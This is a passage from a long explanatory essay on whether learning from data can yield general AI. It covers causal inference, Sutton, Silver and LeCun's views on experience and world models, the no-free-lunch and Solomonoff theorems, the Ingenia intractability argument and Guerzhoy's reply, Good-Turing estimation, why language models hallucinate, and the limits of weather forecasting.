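Javed supports him with the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they relearn by watching their feet. Their brains adapt even though something that had been true for 20 years has stopped being true. He accepts that a few products already do something similar. The software company Cursor, for instance, updates the parameters of its code-completion model from its customers' behaviour, but it pools data from many customers, so no single customer can teach the model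 something particular.

### Watching and intervening

Suppose a factory logs the state of a warning light and a siren. Each is on half the time, and they agree in 90 per cent of the entries. The light's circuit may control the siren, making it match the light 90 per cent of the time. Or a hidden pressure sensor may control both, with the light always matching the sensor and the siren doing so 90 per cent of the time.

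| | Light sets off siren | Hidden sensor controls both |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries with both on | 45% | 45% |
| Log entries with both off | 45% | 45% |
| Log entries with only one on | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the siren when a worker switches on the light by hand | 90% | 50% |

If the sensor controls both the light and the siren, switching on the light by hand has no effect on the siren, which still follows the sensor, and the sensor is active half the time. Even a log with a billion entries would look the same under either wiring. But a worker who switched on the light at 20 random times would expect about 18 sirens if the light sets off the siren, and 10 if the sensor controls both. If she concluded that the light sets off the siren when she heard 15 or more, and that the sensor controls both when she heard fewer, she would be right about 98 per cent of the time or better under either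 wiring.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes P(siren | light), the chance of a siren given that somebody sees the light on, from P(siren | do(light)), the chance given that somebody switches it on. Nobody can calculate the second from the log alone, because the same log fits a value of either 90 or 50 per cent.

Pearl ranks causal questions on three levels: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one level almost always leave some questions at the higher levels open. Here "almost always" means that if someone picked a causal system at random, the chance that watching it would answer every question about intervening would be zero.

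The theorem applies to a learner that has data and no other knowledge. An engineer with both the log and the wiring diagram can work out what the switch will do without touching it. She needs both because the diagram doesn't show how often the siren misfires. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about language models, which may be right about what causes what but wrong about the frequencies.

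### Experiments in the archive

Human writing contains much more than a log of lights and sirens does, including wiring diagrams, repair manuals and reports by people who tried the switch. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing is full of statements about what happens when someone intervenes. A model that learns to reproduce these statements picks up real causal structure, because the writers understood it. The philosopher Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and compares a language model's training to the experimental method, because the model can find, across an enormous range of contexts, which words make a difference to what follows.

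But the light and the siren also vary across many log entries, and that variation does not reveal the wiring. A model also does not necessarily learn from experiments in its training data. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes tests in invented worlds where two quantities usually move in opposite directions, although raising one raises the other. As the share of experimental data rose from none to all in six steps, the models' score for getting the direction of the effect right fell from 0.5 to 0.2, then settled at 0.4. No mixture beat the one without any experiments. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models mostly rely on causal facts common in their training text, and tend to go wrong when the context is unfamiliar.

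Better training may fix these weaknesses, but if a factory's wiring matches no diagram in the archive, someone still has to press the switch.

### Questions that acting cannot answer

Experiments do not settle every causal question either. Suppose a woman steers a boat north and an unseen current pushes it off course. She cannot go back and meet the same current again to find out where she would have ended up if she had steered east. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened cannot answer such questions on its own, however large it is and however much data it has.

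The simplest example in the proof uses a random number between 0 and 1 as the outcome of one action. Depending on which of two rules holds, the outcome of the other action is either the same number or one minus that number. If the first action gave 0.8, the second would have given either 0.8 or 0.2. Over many trials, each action produces every value between 0 and 1 equally often under both rules, so experiments cannot show which rule is true.

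For the boat, we can estimate what would have happened on another heading if we assume that steering and the current act as separate forces, whose effects roughly add up over a short time. Suppose a model predicts that steering north or east moves the boat 10 metres in that direction on average. The woman steered north and ended up 10 metres north and 3 metres east, so the current must have carried her 3 metres east. If she had steered east, she would have finished about 13 metres east. In four simulated physical systems, this correction raised the share of variation in the true answers that the model explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. The correction fails if the disturbance changes the strength of the command, as a worn motor does.

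The corrected model had no extra training data. Its improvement came from combining the observed outcome with an assumption the researchers supplied, so even a system that acts for itself needs the right ideas about how the world works.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) say that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that these data don't contain new theorems and technologies. They add that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think a system that could not do so would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

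"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for agents that learn over months or years in one continuous stream, rather than in short, separate conversations. Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess whether the cake will be good, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it is. An agent rewarded according to experts' guesses gets no credit for a recipe that is better than the experts realise.

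Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Most rewards are slower and harder to interpret than a proof checker's results. Silver and Sutton suggest that a fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and steps, but it might wait months for results, and even then a lower heart rate might be due to a new medicine rather than the assistant's advice. They propose using user feedback to correct the choice of signals, but this helps only with problems that users notice.

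The example of the spirits can also be used against this argument, since people 5,000 years ago acted in the world all day and beliefs in spirits still lasted for millennia. Albert Einstein reached special relativity in 1905 without running any experiments, by reasoning from results and theories that others had published. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel summarizes Sutton's view that a language model trained on data from 1900 could not come up with relativity from scratch. That may be true, but a lack of experiments wouldn't fully explain it.

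### Sutton's objections to language models

Sutton objects to how language models learn, not only to how much data they have. In *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that a model trained to imitate people learns to predict what a person would say, when it should learn to predict what will happen. Patel replied that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton answered that the model does not change if that prediction is wrong. He also says that language models have no goal, and that without one there is no right or wrong thing for them to say.

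The objection about goals applies better to pre-training than to the models companies now release, because reinforcement learning also rewards those for passing tests or solving problems. Patel mentions a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. In June 2026 he argued that generative AI cannot evaluate its own output and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. That claim is too strong, since AI systems with proof checkers have already found new theorems, but it is more plausible for subjects that have nothing like a proof checker.

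His deeper reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any mind, partly because it contains many other minds. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in. On this view, nobody needs to list the unknown unknowns in advance, because the agent learns from them as it encounters them.

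Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason, since the program that generates the data is tiny compared with the world. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers could not simulate its training until experts had worked out what to simulate, but the drone could collect its own echoes from the start. Self-driving cars that learn mostly in simulation are a counterexample. Javed answers that teams of engineers build and correct those simulators, and he would rather have agents build and correct their own.

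Sutton and Patel also disagree about whether human text is a good starting point. Sutton says that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge in principle, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and neglect learning. Patel points out that AlphaGo began with human games and still surpassed the best human players, while AlphaZero began with none and became even better. Human data was unnecessary in Go but did no lasting harm. In other fields it may be essential at first, because reinforcement learning needs some early successes.

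Patel also cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on how people in the Arctic hunt seals. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without poisoning anybody, and no one could work all this out alone. Young hunters learn by imitating their elders. Sutton agrees, but he sees imitation as a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He says that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. But if general intelligence means doing the range of tasks that people do, people learned many of those tasks from one another.

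### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a related criticism. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can yet drive itself everywhere. He thinks language models do well at coding and mathematics because these consist of fairly predictable sequences, and that most of the real world is less predictable. A system that acts needs what researchers call a world model, which should let it imagine an action and predict the resulting state of the world.

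LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA model compresses its input into a description and predicts the next description, rather than every pixel of the next video frame. For a robot reaching for a cup, the description should keep the position of the cup relative to the gripper and drop the reflections on the table. V-JEPA 2 is one such model. Newer work tries to keep these models learning while they are in use. According to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), LeCun and three colleagues have built one that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

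LeCun puts more weight on learning by watching than Sutton, who would have the agent learn from its own actions throughout its life. V-JEPA 2 learned almost entirely from video, with a little robot data added, so it is mainly evidence for learning from recorded data. Evidence that video can teach a robot most of what it needs would support LeCun over Sutton.

Investors have backed both approaches. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion (*Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, Tech Times, 2026). The same article describes research from his circle that found current models of this type still brittle. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, and by September he had recruited six people as cofounders (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Sutton and Javed started Oak Lab in July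 2026 and hope eventually to run an agent on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses (Nichols, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, 2026). Funding on this scale is evidence of investors' confidence, but not much evidence that the methods will work.

### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The result holds however the agent was trained. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices.

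Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. A researcher gives it an either-or goal, to make the door open at most 30 times in 100 presses or to make it open more than 30 times, and arranges that its first move shows which half it is pursuing. She then repeats the question with other numbers. If the robot is good at achieving goals, it will choose the likelier half, and the number at which it switches will be close to the door's true rate of opening. She could do the same for every action in every situation. The error in what she recovers has a limit:

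|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, and P̂ is the estimate of P from the agent's choices. The agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of success is at least 90 per cent of the best agent's. When P is 0.5, the error in P̂ is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and at most about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps.

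For a rare event, however, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If P is one in a thousand, the limit on the error with 101 steps is nearly 0.005, almost five times P, so the agent could satisfy the definition of competence and still treat the event as impossible. A second theorem proves that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model at all.

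The theorem supports LeCun's claim that capable agents need world models, but not Sutton's claim that imitating people cannot produce one. It applies whether the agent learned from text, video or its own actions. If an agent built on a language model can reliably achieve varied, long-range goals in some environment, it has a model of that environment.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see all of it, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A city street meets none of these conditions. Richens and colleagues expect the real world to be harder, and conclude that training an agent to generalise widely there is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. Where nobody can learn such a model, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long-range goals, so it will have to learn some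 things while it acts. They say that this limit applies to "any agent, natural or artificial", which supports Simon's point that people do not fully master markets either.

### Conjecture and criticism

Some critics of scaling doubt that more experience would help much either. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that a lack of theory is holding AI back. He follows Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper, who hold that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try to find fault with them. Observations do not contain the explanations. The hidden sensor appears in neither the factory log nor the results of the 20 trials with the switch. Trials in which the siren sounded half the time would show that the light does not control it, but somebody would still have to think of a sensor.

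Thomas defines intelligence as how efficiently a system creates explanations. By this measure, evolution has none, although it produced much useful knowledge. Language models, which he compares to a pocket calculator, have high competence but low intelligence. Engineers fix the range of things a model can represent when they choose its design, and training only moves the model within that range. To discover kinds of error outside the range, a system would have to be able to change the range.

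This comparison is weak because a language model's range is enormous. People can write down any theory they have thought of, and a model can produce any text that fits within its limits, so relativity was never outside its range. Nobody knows whether human brains can represent more. Finding a good theory among the bad ones is harder than representing it. But a machine can also guess and criticise many times over, which is roughly what AI systems do when they propose proofs and a checker rejects the faulty ones.

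Thomas is more convincing when he says that models learn only during training, so the errors they discover in use usually have no lasting effect on them. Sutton makes the same complaint. Thomas also says that no test of general intelligence can be definitive, which makes it hard to know what evidence would change his mind.

His view fits Einstein better than Silver and Sutton's does, but an explanation of the physical world still has to hold up when tested against observations. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight in 1919 to test Einstein's later theory, general relativity, and criticism alone could not have replaced that measurement.

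### More data or a different kind of data

The factory example shows that an archive cannot answer every question, but the scaling case does not require that it can. People cannot learn everything from an archive either. An engineer who has read every manual still has to press the switch in an unfamiliar factory, and nobody thinks she is less intelligent for it. The causal argument shows that a generally intelligent system must be able to run experiments when it needs them, but not that it must have learned how by running them. A model might learn to design good experiments by reading about thousands of them before it runs any.

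Whether reading is enough probably depends on the skill. People have written down most of how to design a drug trial, but not how a particular mouth must move to say "Paris."

Defenders of scaling can also accept much of what Silver and Sutton recommend, because it broadens what counts as data without weakening the case for more computing power. Amodei already counts reinforcement learning as part of scaling, and Patel expects AI trained on human text to move on to learning from experience. Silver's company needs computing power too. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

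The argument does more to weaken forecasts of how quickly scaling will work. Patel concedes that today's models lack continual learning and need far too many examples. He calculates that a model learns only about one bit from the reward at the end of an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, while an animal learns from everything it sees along the way. Developers can make up for this with more attempts when a computer can check the results. In the physical world, a company can run a thousand copies of an agent and pool what they learn, as Sutton suggests for robots, but this won't shorten a year-long drug trial.

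## What mathematics proves about learning from data

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that no amount of observation can answer some causal questions. People on both sides of the dispute over whether data alone is enough also cite other theorems. Some of these seem to show that learning from data is impossible, and others that an ideal learner could predict almost anything. The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the world.

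### Hume's problem and the no-free-lunch theorem

In the 18th century the philosopher David Hume asked why anybody should expect the future to resemble the past. For example, why should bread nourish people tomorrow just because it always has? Answering that the future has resembled the past up to now is circular, because it uses the past to predict the future, which is the practice that needs justifying. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that no proof can avoid this circularity.

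In 1996 David Wolpert proved a mathematical result related to Hume's point, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a lamp has three switches, which makes eight possible settings. A woman tries six of them and finds that the lamp lights exactly when the first switch is up. The lamp could behave in four ways across the two settings she has not tried. One learner predicts that the rule will hold in both, and another predicts that it will fail in both. If the four ways are equally likely, each learner will get one of the two settings right on average.

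| What the lamp does in the two untried settings | Right answers when betting on the rule | Right answers when betting against it |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule in both | 2 | 0 |
| Follows it in the first only | 1 | 1 |
| Follows it in the second only | 1 | 1 |
| Breaks it in both | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other way of guessing also averages one right answer out of two, because for every possible world in which a guess is right, there is another that fits the same six observations and in which it is wrong. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, treat the theorem as a formal version of a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but every one is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The emeralds alone give no reason to prefer one description to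 the other.

A second version of the theorem drops the averaging. For every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly, although a different learner would get everything right. Engineers have often cited these results as a reason to design a special method for each kind of problem. The results apply to people as well as machines, so averaged over all possible lamps, the woman does no better than a coin toss. A sceptic who takes the theorem to rule out general intelligence therefore cannot use it to show that people can learn something that machines cannot.

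### The reply that the world has structure

Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible worlds with equal weight, and in nearly all of those worlds the data are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. For a file of random bits, the chance that a program at least k bits shorter than the file can print it is at most 2^(1−k). For 10 bits that is one in 512, and for 100 bits it is less than one in 10²⁹.

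Real data are very different from random data, and a trained network can be used to show this. Suppose a table contains 10,000 yes-or-no answers, which take 10,000 bits to write out. If a network gives each right answer a probability of 90 per cent, an engineer can store each answer in about 0.15 bits, or the whole table in roughly 1,500. If the network itself fits into 5,000 bits, the total is about 6,500. The probability that random answers would shrink that much is less than one in 2³⁰⁰⁰. Goldblum and colleagues did this with real tables and with two standard collections of small photographs, and most of the answers shrank by a large amount.

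Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks favour simple patterns in data they were not designed for. Networks built for recognising images still learned from tables about advert clicks and flight delays when the numbers were arranged as if they were pixels. GPT-3 gave simple number sequences far higher probabilities than complicated ones, and even untrained networks with random parameters favoured simpler sequences. They conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem, which fits Sutton's account of general methods replacing specialised ones.

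The preference matters because simple models that fit their training data tend to do well on new data. With R̂ for a model's average loss on its training examples and R for its true risk, as before, one version of the guarantee is:

R ≤ R̂ + √[ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

If a model's description is 5,000 bits long and it is trained on 50,000 examples, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that its true error rate is at most 19 percentage points above its training error. With 5 million examples, the gap is at most 1.9 points at the same confidence level.

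This answers the no-free-lunch theorem only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it guarantees nothing about a kind of traffic signal that a city introduces next year. It doesn't answer Hume either, since the compressibility of past data is itself a fact about the past. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that everyone, including scientists, relies on the same assumption of simplicity and structure.

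### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff worked out how well a learner with unlimited computing power could do in a structured world. His predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones, which can encode anything a computer can store. It starts with every possible program, drops those whose output does not match the sequence so far, and predicts the next digit by a weighted vote of the rest. A program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight.

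Let qₜ be the predictor's probability that digit number t is a one, and pₜ the true probability. Solomonoff's theorem, which Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, restates and extends, limits the expected total of the squared errors:

E[ (q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)² + … ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K + a constant

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The proof starts from the fact that the true process is among the candidates, with a weight of about 2^−K. The predictor's probability for any run of digits is therefore at least about 2^−K times the true probability. So the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predictor's never exceeds K ln 2 plus a constant, however long the run. The expected value of that logarithm is a sum of penalties, one for each digit, and each squared error is at most half the penalty for its digit.

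If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the limit on total error is about 347, leaving aside the constant. Giving a 50 per cent chance to a digit that is certain adds 0.25 to the total, so the predictor could make at most about 1,390 such guesses. The limit is the same for a thousand digits or a trillion, so the average error per digit falls towards zero as the sequence grows.

The theorem also covers processes that involve chance. If someone who knew the true probabilities would still guess wrong a million times, Hutter's bound implies that the predictor will make at most about 38,000 more mistakes than that person, again for a 1,000-bit program.

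The process must be computable, but it doesn't have to be ergodic or unchanging. Peters's losing bet qualifies, and so does a casino that replaces a fair die with a loaded one. A process that changes needs a longer program, which also describes when the change happens and what comes next. If this raises the length from 1,000 bits to 1,500, the limit on the total error rises from 347 to 520. Non-ergodicity or change alone therefore isn't enough to make Landgrebe and Smith's case. They would have to argue that a market has no such program, or that its program is too long for anyone to learn.

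Solomonoff's predictor also has no unknown unknowns among computable processes, because every one of them is on its list from the beginning.

### What the bound leaves out

No computer can run this predictor, because finding out which programs will eventually print a matching sequence would require solving the halting problem. Rathmanner and Hutter regard it as a gold standard for real systems to approximate, much as chess programs approximate perfect play without computing it.

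*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* explains that the approximations are also limited, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor, someone can write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is then wrong every time, even though the program generating the sequence is barely longer than the predictor. Some predictors can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but they must be about that complex themselves. If brains are computable, these limits apply to them too. A defender of scaling can answer that a learner only needs to handle the sequences that the world produces.

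The limit can also be very large. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for a city's traffic, but if it were a billion bits, the theorem would allow a total squared error of 347 million. The constant depends on the programming language used to measure the length, and for short sequences it may matter more than the rest of the formula.

The bound applies to the whole sequence and doesn't limit when the errors occur. A process can be regular for a million steps and then change, and the predictor may be almost certain of the wrong digit at that moment. Rathmanner and Hutter note that after a long run of ones, the predictor gives a slightly higher probability to a zero if the length of the run is a round number such as 1,000,000 than if it is 982,093, because a shorter program can describe a change after a million digits.

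Finally, the total squared error does not reflect how much harm each error causes. A single squared error is at most 1, even if it kills the agent. The limit on regret for agents that discover new states has the same weakness. A good forecaster still needs a way to decide which risks to take.

### The Ingenia theorem

Solomonoff's predictor assumes unlimited computation, which no real system has. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, which Landgrebe and Smith would not. But they argue that nobody can build such a mind by learning from data in a realistic amount of time, and they believe this rules out human-like AI for the foreseeable future.

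They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, without any errors in the data. She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies this condition:

Pr[ A(s) is in Bₛ ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

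Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The bars denote the size of a set. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a question are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and her program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length in bits of a description of the situation, grows, but not too fast. She does not have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

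The theorem is that this problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow far faster than its size. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps for n-bit situations needs about a million steps for 20 bits, but more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe for 300 bits.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove the theorem by contradiction, starting from a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. Someone receives pairs of inputs and yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either a small, fast program predicts every answer or no program of that size does noticeably better than random guessing. She has to work out which is true.

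Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. The puzzle-solver could give it the pairs as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on fresh pairs, and repeat this several times. If the best program did better than a coin flip, the perfect program must exist, and if not, it almost certainly doesn't. The puzzle-solver would then have solved an intractable puzzle efficiently, which is impossible, so the learning method cannot exist.

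Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may impress people but will behave differently from them in a vast number of situations. They add that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the theorem is about a different problem. He points out that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so every step would still hold if someone replaced "what people do" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The theorem would then show that no one can train a network to recognise those images, but researchers did so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness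 is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The informal argument and the proof use different distributions of situations and behaviours. The informal argument's distribution describes human beings, but the proof allows any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and the appendix requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution". So van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists had known in broad terms since the 1980s. Human behaviour is only one distribution, and a highly structured one, so it may be easier to learn. Hard general problems often have easy cases. For example, no one knows a fast way to decide, for every list of logical conditions, whether all the conditions can be satisfied together, but it is easy when each condition mentions at most two variables.

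Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij and her colleagues consider it important that they restrict themselves to distributions a computer can sample efficiently. He answers that this still admits a great many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, including some that generate strings of symbols no person would ever produce.

Guerzhoy also considers a better rejoinder. People with enough paper can follow any procedure, including ones that scramble messages so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. Human behaviour might therefore contain patterns that are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become easy if the data include the steps written on the paper. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the result, so failing to predict it is not interesting. We could add that people don't learn such codes from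 examples either, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it.

Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. The Ingenia theorem resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, because both rule out a learner that can cope with every world in a huge collection, and neither shows that ours is one of the hard ones. Children are another reason for doubt, because they come to behave like the people around them within a few years, so human behaviour must be learnable by a system with the right starting point. Evolution may have supplied that starting point using vast resources, but nobody has proved that engineers can't find one. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has shown general AI to be inevitable.

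### Estimating what the data lack

A learner cannot use any of these theorems to work out how much is missing from its own data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while working on German codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

If a naturalist catches 1,000 moths in a wood and 60 species appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next moth belongs to a species she has not yet caught is 60/1,000, or 6 per cent. Only those 60 moths belong to species that do not appear among the other 999. If each moth was equally likely to have been caught last, there was a 6 per cent chance that the last one belonged to a species she had not caught before. With a sample of this size, the estimate is likely to be right to within about two percentage points.

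This gives a firmer basis to the earlier advice to set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of". But the estimate covers only the total probability of the unseen species. The missing 6 per cent could be a hundred or so uncommon species or a million extremely rare ones, and the naturalist learns nothing about what they look like or whether any of them eats wool. If she had caught each species in her sample at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though she could easily have missed a species that makes up a millionth of the moths.

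The estimate also assumes that the next moth comes from the same source as the others, so it doesn't apply in a different wood, or in the same wood after a new species has arrived.

An engineer also has to decide what counts as a kind. No two pictures from a car's camera are identical, so if every picture is its own kind, all of them are singletons and the estimate is 100 per cent. If the only kinds are "vehicle", "person" and "other", there will be no singletons and the estimate will be zero. A trailer full of traffic lights counts as new only under a scheme that separates it from other trailers, and someone has to design that scheme before knowing which differences will matter.

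### Why language models state falsehoods

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech applied the same count to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They studied arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. No pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so a model has to guess the date unless it was in the training data.

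Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 60 of those birthdays appear only once. By the Good-Turing argument, about 6 per cent of further birthday mentions from the same source would be for people whose birthdays the text never gives. A pre-trained model that produces birthdays in the same proportions as the source will state dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. It will therefore invent about 6 per cent of the birthdays it states, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

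In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues argue that models keep hallucinating after later training because of the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none. They propose taking points off for mistakes. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

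The lower limit applies only to facts that nobody could infer from other facts. It doesn't apply to sums, because a model can learn the method, or to a model that declines to answer or looks the fact up. The results therefore don't show that learning from data must fail. They do show that a model can produce a fluent sentence on a subject where it has no information, and that pre-training alone doesn't teach it to stop.

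### Becoming aware of a new possibility

When a new kind of thing turns up, a learner has to assign it a probability. Bayes' rule, the usual rule for learning from evidence, adjusts the probabilities of possibilities already on the list but cannot add a new one. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case called "reverse Bayesianism". Under this rule, a person who discovers a new possibility takes some probability from the old ones but keeps the ratios between their probabilities the same.

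When the roulette player who knew only European wheels learns about 00, the rule requires her to keep her original 37 numbers equally likely, but it does not fix the probability of 00. She could give 00 a probability of 1 in 38, which leaves 1 in 38 for each of the others and is correct for a fair wheel. She could also give it 10 per cent, which leaves about 2.4 per cent for each of the others.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she is working late, but he sees her go into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. An affair should now seem less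 likely relative to friendship, because a party would explain what he saw if the two are just friends. Reverse Bayesianism works for the roulette wheel because 00 has no bearing on whether the ball is more likely to land on 17 than on 18.

Rathmanner and Hutter propose that a scientist who thinks of a hypothesis late should give it the weight it would have had in Solomonoff's scheme from the start, 2 to the power of minus its length, and then judge it against all the old evidence. A theory that fits the data by adding one special case after another will be long and so get little weight. They contrast the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe with the simpler system of Copernicus. A scientist can use this method to decide how seriously to take the idea of a moving Earth once somebody has suggested it, but not to come up with the idea.

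In later work, Karni and Vierø describe a person who knows she may be missing something and assigns a probability to an outcome she cannot yet describe. The Good-Turing estimate could supply that probability for moths, or for anything sampled in large numbers from a stable source. Knight's manufacturer, whose product is unprecedented, has no collection in which to count the singletons.

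## How well records of the past predict complex processes

Theorems describe what a learner could do in various possible worlds, but people can only find out how predictable our own world is by making predictions and checking them. Meteorologists, social scientists and forecasters of world events do this. Their results help show whether a bad prediction comes from missing data, a weak method or the unpredictability of the process itself, and whether people predict better than machines.

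### Chaos and the two-week limit

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, based on measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations. The estimate always contains errors, which grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, and meteorologists came to see two weeks as the limit of useful forecasting.

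If errors only doubled steadily, there would be no fixed limit, because halving the starting error would always extend the forecast by another five days. In 1969, Edward Lorenz published an argument for a stricter limit. Errors in small features, such as one misplaced thunderstorm, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the larger ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors take five days to spread from systems 1,000 kilometres across to systems twice that size, and that each smaller step takes two-thirds as long as the one above it. The steps take 5, 3.3, 2.2 and 1.5 days and so on, and never add up to more than 15 days, however small the system where the error starts. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, in which each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less.

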